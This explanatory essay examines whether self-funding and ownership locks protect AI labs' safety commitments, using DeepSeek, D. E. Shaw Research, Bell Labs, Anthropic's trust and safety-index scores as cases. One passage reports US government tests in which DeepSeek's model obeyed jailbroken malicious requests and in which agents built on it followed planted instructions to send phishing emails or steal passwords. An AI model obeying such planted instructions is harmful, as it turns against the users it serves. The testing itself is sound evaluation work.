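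Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, report that DeepSeek soon wanted at least 10 billion yuan more, partly for computing capacity, and had begun preparing to list its shares. In July it suspended the funding talks, partly because Liang was frustrated that comments attributed to him at an investor meeting had spread online. Bloomberg had not verified the transcript, so the leaked minutes are somewhat uncertain evidence about DeepSeek.

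The pause did not last. *China’s AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that DeepSeek raised about $15 billion in October after twice increasing its target. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the round was complete. The amount is about 21 times High-Flyer's estimated fees for 2025. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times said in *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) that the company meant to spend the money on training, computing and recruitment. DeepSeek is also building a large data center in Inner Mongolia.

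Self-funding had never made DeepSeek independent of its suppliers, since a lab with plenty of its owner's money can still be unable to buy the chips it prefers. According to the leaked minutes, the Chinese company Huawei allocated DeepSeek 16,000 of its newest AI chips, fewer than it sold to some bigger firms. Liang said he was buying them mainly to support the Chinese chip industry.

### DeepSeek's safety record

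DeepSeek has shown little sign of using its freedom to do more about safety. In July 2026 a panel of seven experts gave it an F in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). It scored 0.47 out of 4.3 and ranked eighth of nine companies. It failed in four of the six areas, including risk assessment and plans for controlling very advanced AI, and got a D- in the other two. It had not published a framework for recognizing and responding to severe risks.

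The index relies mostly on public evidence, and DeepSeek was one of four companies that did not return the institute's survey, so any safety work it kept private would not have raised its grade. The institute also campaigns for stricter control of AI, though the experts assigned the grades. A failing grade means that outsiders have very little evidence that DeepSeek is managing severe risks, but people there may still be working on them.

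DeepSeek has published a small amount of safety research, far less than Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Its 2025 paper on R1 in the journal Nature included safety tests and described the model's built-in safeguards as moderate, at about the level of an early version of GPT-4o. DeepSeek acknowledged in the paper that people could train those safeguards away because the weights were public. In December 2024, DeepSeek joined other Chinese companies in voluntarily promising, among other things, to test models for safety.

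US government tests found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's earlier models. In September 2025 the standards agency NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which covered three DeepSeek models and four American ones. When testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. In simulations, some of these agents sent phishing emails or stole passwords.

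The US government is not a neutral judge, as the commerce secretary used the results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But a gap between 94% and 8% is too large to dismiss as hostile wording, and anyone can download the models and repeat the tests.

NIST's newer test, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), measured only the model's capabilities and cost, so it does not show whether DeepSeek has fixed these problems. NIST judged V4 to be about eight months behind the best American models, whereas the tests DeepSeek chose had made it look only about two months behind. By then DeepSeek was discussing its first outside investment, so it had a financial reason to choose flattering tests, though labs with every kind of funding do this.

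### Was it the money?

Comparing DeepSeek with other Chinese labs helps separate the effect of its funding from that of Chinese regulation. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud work under the same national rules, and neither has published a safety framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gives their scores from seven months earlier.

| Lab | Main funding | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
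| Z.ai | Outside investors | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Parent company | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |

In December, DeepSeek scored between the other two, so self-funding did not obviously make it better or worse. By July it had fallen well behind. New investors cannot explain the drop, because the institute stopped collecting evidence for the index on June 3, before DeepSeek's first outside funding round closed. The institute had also added measures of safety incidents and military use, which may have affected the scores. xAI and the French company Mistral also received failing scores, and neither was funded by a hedge fund.

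The institute's panel thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected the rules they work under. Chinese law requires public chatbots to block a wide range of content, including political criticism. NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. DeepSeek had worked to control its models' answers where the government demanded it, so it still faced outside demands despite having no outside investors.

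Self-funding may also have weakened pressure from customers. A business that lets an AI agent read its email has good reason to demand one that strangers can't hijack, and a lab that needs such customers has to respond. DeepSeek could ignore them. That might help explain why its agents were so easy to hijack, but so might a shortage of staff or computing power. If the hijacking rate falls now that DeepSeek has investors and plans to list its shares, commercial pressure will look like a more important factor.

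Liang's own aims probably explain more. In its introduction to the 2024 interview, ChinaTalk noted that DeepSeek's mission statement was about curiosity and did not mention safety. ChinaTalk also found no discussion of the dangers of advanced AI in the 2026 minutes, which covered four hours. Liang may have discussed those dangers elsewhere, and investors may not have asked about them, but he spoke at length about what he wanted the lab to study and did not include reducing them.

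In the earlier computing example, an owner without customers can choose how much weight to give product results and safety results. If the lab was small enough, High-Flyer's income could have paid for it whether it used half its computing power for safety or almost none.

The head of a lab does not always own it. According to ChinaTalk, Demis Hassabis joined Google to get resources for DeepMind's research, later complained that he had become just another employee, and resigned in August 2026. Liang had no parent company to overrule him, so his lab followed his judgment more closely than DeepMind followed Hassabis's, including on safety.

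### D. E. Shaw Research

David Shaw has kept a self-funded lab going for much longer by choosing a problem he could afford. He was a computer scientist at Columbia University before he went into finance and started the quantitative hedge fund D. E. Shaw in 1988. In 2001 he stepped back from running it to do research full time. His fortune has paid for most of D. E. Shaw Research, a separate lab in New York.

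The lab simulates how the atoms in a protein move, which can help researchers design drugs. Ordinary supercomputers could follow a protein for only a few millionths of a second, but many important movements take a thousandth of a second or more. Shaw's team therefore designed its own chips and built a machine called Anton, which began working in 2008. In 2010 the team reported a simulation covering a thousandth of a second, about 100 times as long as the previous record.

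Few investors would have waited seven years for a computer that could do only one kind of calculation. A government agency might have paid for it, but probably only after several rounds of review. Shaw could judge the technical risk himself, and the people he hired didn't have to reapply for funding every few years.

He also chose the problem and remained the lab's chief scientist, so scientists who thought another problem was more important had to work elsewhere. When DeepMind's AlphaFold began predicting the shapes of proteins without simulating how they move, no outside reviewer could force the lab to change its approach. That may have been good, because a protein's shape does not reveal everything about how it moves. But an owner who is wrong about a research approach can keep paying for it much longer than a grant agency would.

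From 2010 the lab also made an Anton machine available to other scientists without charge, for noncommercial research, at a supercomputing center in Pittsburgh. The lab has since moved further into drug discovery, and in 2022 the drug company Eli Lilly paid it $60 million for rights to one of its compounds. Such deals help fund the lab, but they also give it a reason to favor proteins that drug companies care about.

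Shaw's lab does not publish its budget, so outsiders cannot calculate its coverage ratio. It has lasted 25 years partly because one machine could stay ahead of its rivals for a long time. Liang chose a field where competitors kept spending more, and he needed outside funding after three years.

### Bell Labs

According to ChinaTalk, Liang has also taken inspiration from Bell Labs, although he does not see DeepSeek as a copy of it. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, set up Bell Labs in 1925. The local telephone companies it owned paid AT&T a small percentage of their revenue, part of which funded research, and AT&T's factories paid for work on equipment. Regulators generally let the telephone companies recover these costs through their prices, so the research was funded by callers, who usually had no other company to switch to.

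This money was far steadier than trading profits. It let Bell Labs hire scientists for long careers and wait for results. Three of its physicists invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published the mathematical theory of information a year later. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found radiation left over from the Big Bang while trying to get rid of the noise in a radio antenna.

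AT&T chose the general direction of the research. Its managers supported the work that led to the transistor because they wanted something more reliable than the vacuum tubes in telephone equipment. They could also stop work that seemed to threaten the business. The engineer Clarence Hickman had built an answering machine by the mid-1930s, but AT&T kept it off the market. The historian Mark Clark found that managers feared people would use the telephone less if someone could record their conversations.

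High-Flyer had no such reason to suppress DeepSeek's research, because its trading profits did not depend on public trust in AI. But Liang's fortune rose from about $16.7 billion to $36 billion after the June round, according to Fan and Li. A finding that made advanced AI look too dangerous to sell could now cost him billions of dollars, even though he still controls the lab.

The US government also influenced what Bell Labs shared. It sued AT&T for monopoly in 1949, and AT&T began licensing the transistor widely while the case was pending. A 1956 settlement required AT&T to license its existing patents for free and kept it out of most other businesses. In a 2020 study, Martin Watzinger and colleagues found that the free licensing led other companies to build more on Bell's inventions, mainly outside telephone equipment. Much of Bell Labs' openness therefore came from government pressure,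 whereas DeepSeek published its methods by choice.

Bell Labs lost its protected income when the government broke up the telephone system in 1984. AT&T then had to compete for customers, which gave it more reason to ask how research would affect sales. In 1996 it moved most of Bell Labs into a new equipment company, Lucent, whose sales collapsed a few years later when the telecommunications boom ended. By 2008 Bell Labs had almost entirely stopped doing basic physics research.

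The decline took more than 20 years because the scientists and their habits remained after the money that had brought them together was gone. Yann LeCun joined Bell Labs in 1988, four years after the breakup, and his group developed neural networks that read handwriting on checks. These networks became an important basis for modern AI.

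## When financial independence protects a safety commitment

Bell Labs, DeepSeek and D. E. Shaw Research all used their independence for research that few outside investors would have funded. A lab could use the same freedom to hold back a dangerous model, but only if the people who control it want to, and still want to when waiting becomes expensive. Independence is most likely to protect a safety commitment under five conditions:

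1. The owner's surplus covers the cost of the research.
2. The surplus does not itself depend on selling AI.
3. Whoever controls the lab holds the safety commitment.
4. The commitment binds that person too.
5. Outsiders can check whether the lab keeps it.

Nobody has tested these conditions together, so they are a checklist rather than an established rule. A lab with too little money of its own will come under pressure to break its safety commitments, but a lab may also break them without pressure if its owner is indifferent to them.

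### Investors who agree to wait

D. E. Shaw Research seems to meet both financial conditions, and DeepSeek met them until its plans outgrew High-Flyer's income. A lab without a rich owner can try to get similar freedom by raising money from patient investors.

After leaving OpenAI, Ilya Sutskever tried to protect safety work from commercial pressure. In June 2024 he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, planning to sell nothing until the company had built a safe AI far more capable than people. Gross told Reuters that they wanted investors who would accept a couple of years of research before any product. The company raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion.

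That money is savings, not a surplus. It would last six years if the company spent $500 million a year, but only about 13 days at the rate of OpenAI's operating costs in the third quarter of 2026. The investors still expect the company to make money from AI eventually, so their patience only delays commercial pressure.

Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025, then hired its chief executive, Daniel Gross, and Ilya Sutskever took over the role. In November 2025 the company still had no product and had published almost nothing that would let outsiders assess its safety work. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release something earlier than planned, partly because people would prepare better for powerful AI if they could see it. He may be right, but his change of mind shows how much the plan depends on one person's judgment.

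### Control without discipline

Mark Zuckerberg has more freedom from investors than almost any other head of a large company. He owns about 13% of Meta, mostly in shares with ten votes each. If all other shares had one vote, his part of the total would be:

(13 × 10) / (13 × 10 + 87) = 60%

Other shareholders therefore cannot outvote him even if they all agree. In 2019 a proposal for an independent board chair failed although about 68% of outside shareholders' votes supported it.

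In October 2022 the investor Brad Gerstner urged Meta to cut jobs and spend no more than $5 billion a year on the metaverse, Mark Zuckerberg's plan for shared virtual worlds. Zuckerberg cut jobs, but losses at the division responsible for the metaverse rose from $13.7 billion in 2022 to $16.1 billion in 2023. He could have protected a large safety program from investors in the same way, though he could also ignore investors who wanted one.

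Financial independence frees a lab from outside pressure to do more safety work as well as pressure to do less, so the lab's priorities move closer to its owner's. Suppose one owner wants to give safety 40% of a lab's computing power and another wants to give it 2%. Customers, investors and staff push each lab halfway toward 10%, so the labs end up at 25% and 6%. If both labs become independent, they move to 40% and 2%. The average rises from 15.5% to 21%, but the less cautious lab's share falls by two thirds. If a catastrophe at either lab would hurt everyone, the world may well be worse off.

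Courts and regulators can still discipline an owner when shareholders cannot. One of the experts who graded AI companies for the Future of Life Institute noted that a jury found against Meta for $375 million over children's safety. But courts usually act after the harm is done, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders wanted safeguards but did not control the company. When Google bought it in 2014 for a reported £400 million, the founders got Google to promise an ethics board. Google never disclosed who sat on it. The founders then spent years negotiating for more autonomy.

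The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks with DeepMind's founders. The founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build, so they had suggested, among other ideas, a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. Google had funded DeepMind's research for years and wanted to benefit from it. The newspaper said a board of mostly senior Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work.

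DeepMind's founders had much more bargaining power before they sold the company to Google than afterward, when they depended on Google to cover DeepMind's large losses. If they had made a separate legal structure a condition of the sale, Google would have had to either give up full control or not buy the company.

### Promises that an owner can delete

An owner who makes a promise alone can usually withdraw it without anyone else's consent. Elon Musk's xAI changed its charter in April 2023 to become a benefit corporation, whose stated purpose was to help society and the environment. It dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing the change, and was still describing itself in court as a benefit corporation as late as May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute. The promise did not bind Musk, who controlled the company, and outsiders did not notice for about a year that it had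 been dropped.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their AI became too dangerous. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) quotes Sabina Nong, who led the evidence gathering for the institute, as saying that Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely".

Two of these four labs get most of their money from AI sales, and the other two, Google DeepMind and Meta, get most of theirs from advertising profits. If independence from AI customers were enough to protect a safety commitment, Google DeepMind and Meta should have kept theirs better than the other two labs did. Competition is a more likely explanation for the retreat, since all four labs face it.

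### How an ownership lock works

A lab can try to protect its commitments with an ownership lock, a legal device that keeps control away from those who supply the money. It usually takes four steps:

1. The company creates a special share that carries votes but no claim on profits.
2. It gives the share to someone who is supposed to protect its purpose, such as a group of trustees.
3. Its charter fixes the holder's power as a percentage of votes or a number of board seats, so that selling more stock does not dilute it.
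4. The charter sets out how the holder can lose that power.

Two features of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust help protect the company's safety commitments from financial pressure. Anthropic created the trust's share when it closed a funding round in 2023, before it had raised most of its money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the trust now elects four of the company's seven directors, though one of those seats needs an additional approval. The trustees also hold no Anthropic stock and receive no share of its profits. Anthropic pays them only for their service, so delaying a model would not cost them money.

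The trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote. Four of the five seats were filled at the time of the listing, so three trustees could decide who joined them. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees who thought a release was reckless would have to work through the directors they had elected, or replace them.

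Anthropic's seven founders have the other means of control, a single share with 50.1% of the votes on everything that goes to stockholders generally, including the election of the other three directors. A majority of the founders must agree on how to use it. If they can't, its votes split in the same proportions as the public's, so the public's majority wins. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. If only three founders were left, two of them could therefore control most of the votes.

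Each founder also has about 240 million ordinary shares. Together, these shares make up roughly a tenth of the company, and the founders have promised to give away 80% of them. They would then own about 2% of Anthropic and still hold 50.1% of the general vote. If Zuckerberg gave away 80% of his Meta shares under its present structure, his share of the vote would fall from 60% to about 21%. Anthropic's lock lets the founders give away most of their shares without losing control, but it also means they could stay in charge with little of their own money at stake.

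### Who can open Anthropic's locks

Critics doubted for years that the trust could resist investors. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it and that Anthropic had not published the details. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could still terminate it. One way to do so under the earlier charter required 85% of the voting power, according to Longterm Wiki's *Source Check*.

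The listing moved much of this power from investors to insiders. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders in a general vote, and employees other than the founders receive a special class of stock that votes only on certain matters.

Requiring employees' support is a real obstacle, because many of them joined Anthropic for its mission and could refuse. But many also own ordinary stock. OpenAI's staff also had a financial stake in their company when they threatened to leave in 2023 unless Sam Altman returned. Even a trust with a legal majority on the board might face a similar threat from employees.

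The people who enforce a safety commitment also have to be independent of those they supervise. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI's board, but nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on that board, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site. Those nine must therefore oversee decisions they made as company directors.

### What happens when companies go public

Evidence from other industries suggests that Anthropic's listing could affect its research even if shareholders never win a vote. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Shai Bernstein compared American companies that went public with others that applied to do so and then withdrew. Companies may withdraw because their research is going badly, which would bias the comparison. To avoid this, Bernstein used changes in the Nasdaq stock index during the two months after each application as a natural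 experiment, since a falling market leads some companies to withdraw for reasons unrelated to their research.

Invented numbers show how the method works. Suppose 90% of applicants go public when the market rises and 75% when it falls. If the applicants from rising markets later have 6% fewer citations per patent, and the market affected their patents only through the listing, then 15 extra listings per 100 companies must explain the whole difference:

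6% / 15% = 40%

Bernstein estimated that companies that went public produced about as many patents as they would have if they had stayed private, but that other inventors cited those patents about 40% less. More of the companies' inventors left, and those who stayed produced less influential work. The companies partly made up for this by hiring new inventors and buying other firms.

The decline was smaller when the chief executive also chaired the board, which suggests that protection from shareholders helps. Anthropic's founders have far more protection than a chief executive gets from chairing the board. Still, a voting lock can't stop researchers from leaving once they can sell their shares. Patent citations also don't measure safety, and Bernstein's estimate applies best to companies that might have withdrawn their offerings in a weak market, which Anthropic probably would not have done.

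### Companies owned by foundations

Denmark has a stricter arrangement, in which foundations control many companies, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. A founder who gives a company to such a foundation can't take it back, and a government agency supervises the foundation and must approve major changes to its charter.

In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish companies owned by foundations changed owners and managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and survived longer. This fits the idea that patient owners lead to patient management. But founders may be more likely to set up a foundation when their company is already stable, so foundation ownership may not fully explain these differences.

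A patient owner also may not be cautious, and a foundation can use its control to demand better commercial results as easily as to protect a company from such demands. Novo Nordisk's foundation has about 28% of the company's shares and 77% of the votes. In October 2025, while the company was losing ground in the obesity drug market, the foundation pushed for a faster overhaul of the board than the directors wanted, and the chair and six other directors left. A lab's trust therefore needs a clear duty to put safety first in some situations. Anthropic's public purpose includes safety, but its directors must also consider stockholders' interests.

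### Comparing labs by income

The Future of Life Institute's newest AI Safety Index, which gave DeepSeek an F, also allows a rough comparison of labs with different kinds of income. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and preparation for extreme dangers. Seven experts graded the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six results. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

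| Lab | Main funding before June 2026 | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sales and investors | 2.64 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Sales and investors | 2.10 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company | 1.76 | 2.01 |
| Meta | Parent company | 1.06 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Sales and investors | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Parent company | Not graded | 0.87 |
| xAI | Investors, then parent company | 1.23 | 0.65 |
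| DeepSeek | Owner's trading firm | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Sales and investors | Not graded | 0.33 |

The four labs that rely on sales and investors average 1.54 in the 2026 edition, and the four with a parent company, counting xAI, average 1.21. The averages differ by at least this much in 46 of the 70 ways to split the eight scores into two groups of four, so the gap is no evidence that income matters. DeepSeek is the only self-funded lab, so its low score could be due to anything about the lab, not just its funding.

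The scores also change a lot when funding stays the same. DeepSeek's score almost tripled between summer and winter 2025 and then fell by more than half, although High-Flyer funded the company throughout. Anthropic's sales grew sharply in the year to summer 2026, while its score rose by only 0.02. The institute changed some indicators between editions, so small differences over time mean little.

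The labs' nationality matches the ranking better than their income does. American companies own five of the nine labs, including the top four, which would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. That figure overstates the pattern, because someone who searches nine labs for patterns will probably find one. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan he would not speculate on whether the top three did well because they were American or because they were the richest and had been working on AI the longest.

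The index also can't fully separate ownership from safety, because one of its indicators scores companies on their legal structure. A lab with a safety trust gets credit for it, whether or not the trust has changed any decision. This doesn't explain the whole ranking. Even without the governance area, the top four would stay in the same order, though Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, calculated from their letter grades, would shrink from 0.45 to 0.34 points.

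### Anthropic against the five conditions

Anthropic clearly fails one of the five conditions, that its surplus should not depend on selling AI, and at best partly meets the others.

It can pay for its research for now. Anthropic had about $131 billion in hand before the listing and expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, according to Zinner, for a total of $248 billion. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from October 2026, so the money would cover three and a half years at that rate:

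$248 billion / $70.7 billion = 3.5

But Anthropic's spending commitments total roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and it can meet them only by selling much more AI. Its protections against investor control do not remove that need. Amazon and Google hold non-voting stakes of 14.6% and 13.4%, but they and other suppliers also have contracts with Anthropic. Some of those contracts set out the suppliers' rights if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. Zinner found no sign that a supplier has used those rights to press the company on safety or anything else.

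The people in control have shown some commitment to safety. The founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and in 2026 they refused the Pentagon's terms at the risk of losing billions of dollars. But they have also made their promise to pause depend on what competitors do. The trustees have experience in global health, national security, economics and physics, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

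It is less certain that the commitment binds the founders. Suppose tests suggested delaying a new model by 90 days, but Dario Amodei wanted to release it. At the listing price of $83, each founder's shares were worth about $20 billion, so a delay that reduced the price by 10% would cost a founder $2 billion on paper. The trustees would lose nothing, and the directors they elect could outvote the rest of the board and, if necessary, replace Amodei. That makes Anthropic's safeguard stronger than any at Meta or xAI. But the founders might then persuade employees to help them overrule the trust, and as far as the public knows, the trust has not yet stopped a release that management wanted.

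Outsiders can check more at Anthropic than at most labs. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic publishes both a description of how its models should behave and the standing instructions it gives them. It has also committed to outside audits, though one of the institute's experts objected that there was still no independent audit of its safety tests. The panel wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones. Some dangers are hard to quantify, but as long as the thresholds depend on judgment, Anthropic could release a model too early and still claim that it had followed its policy.
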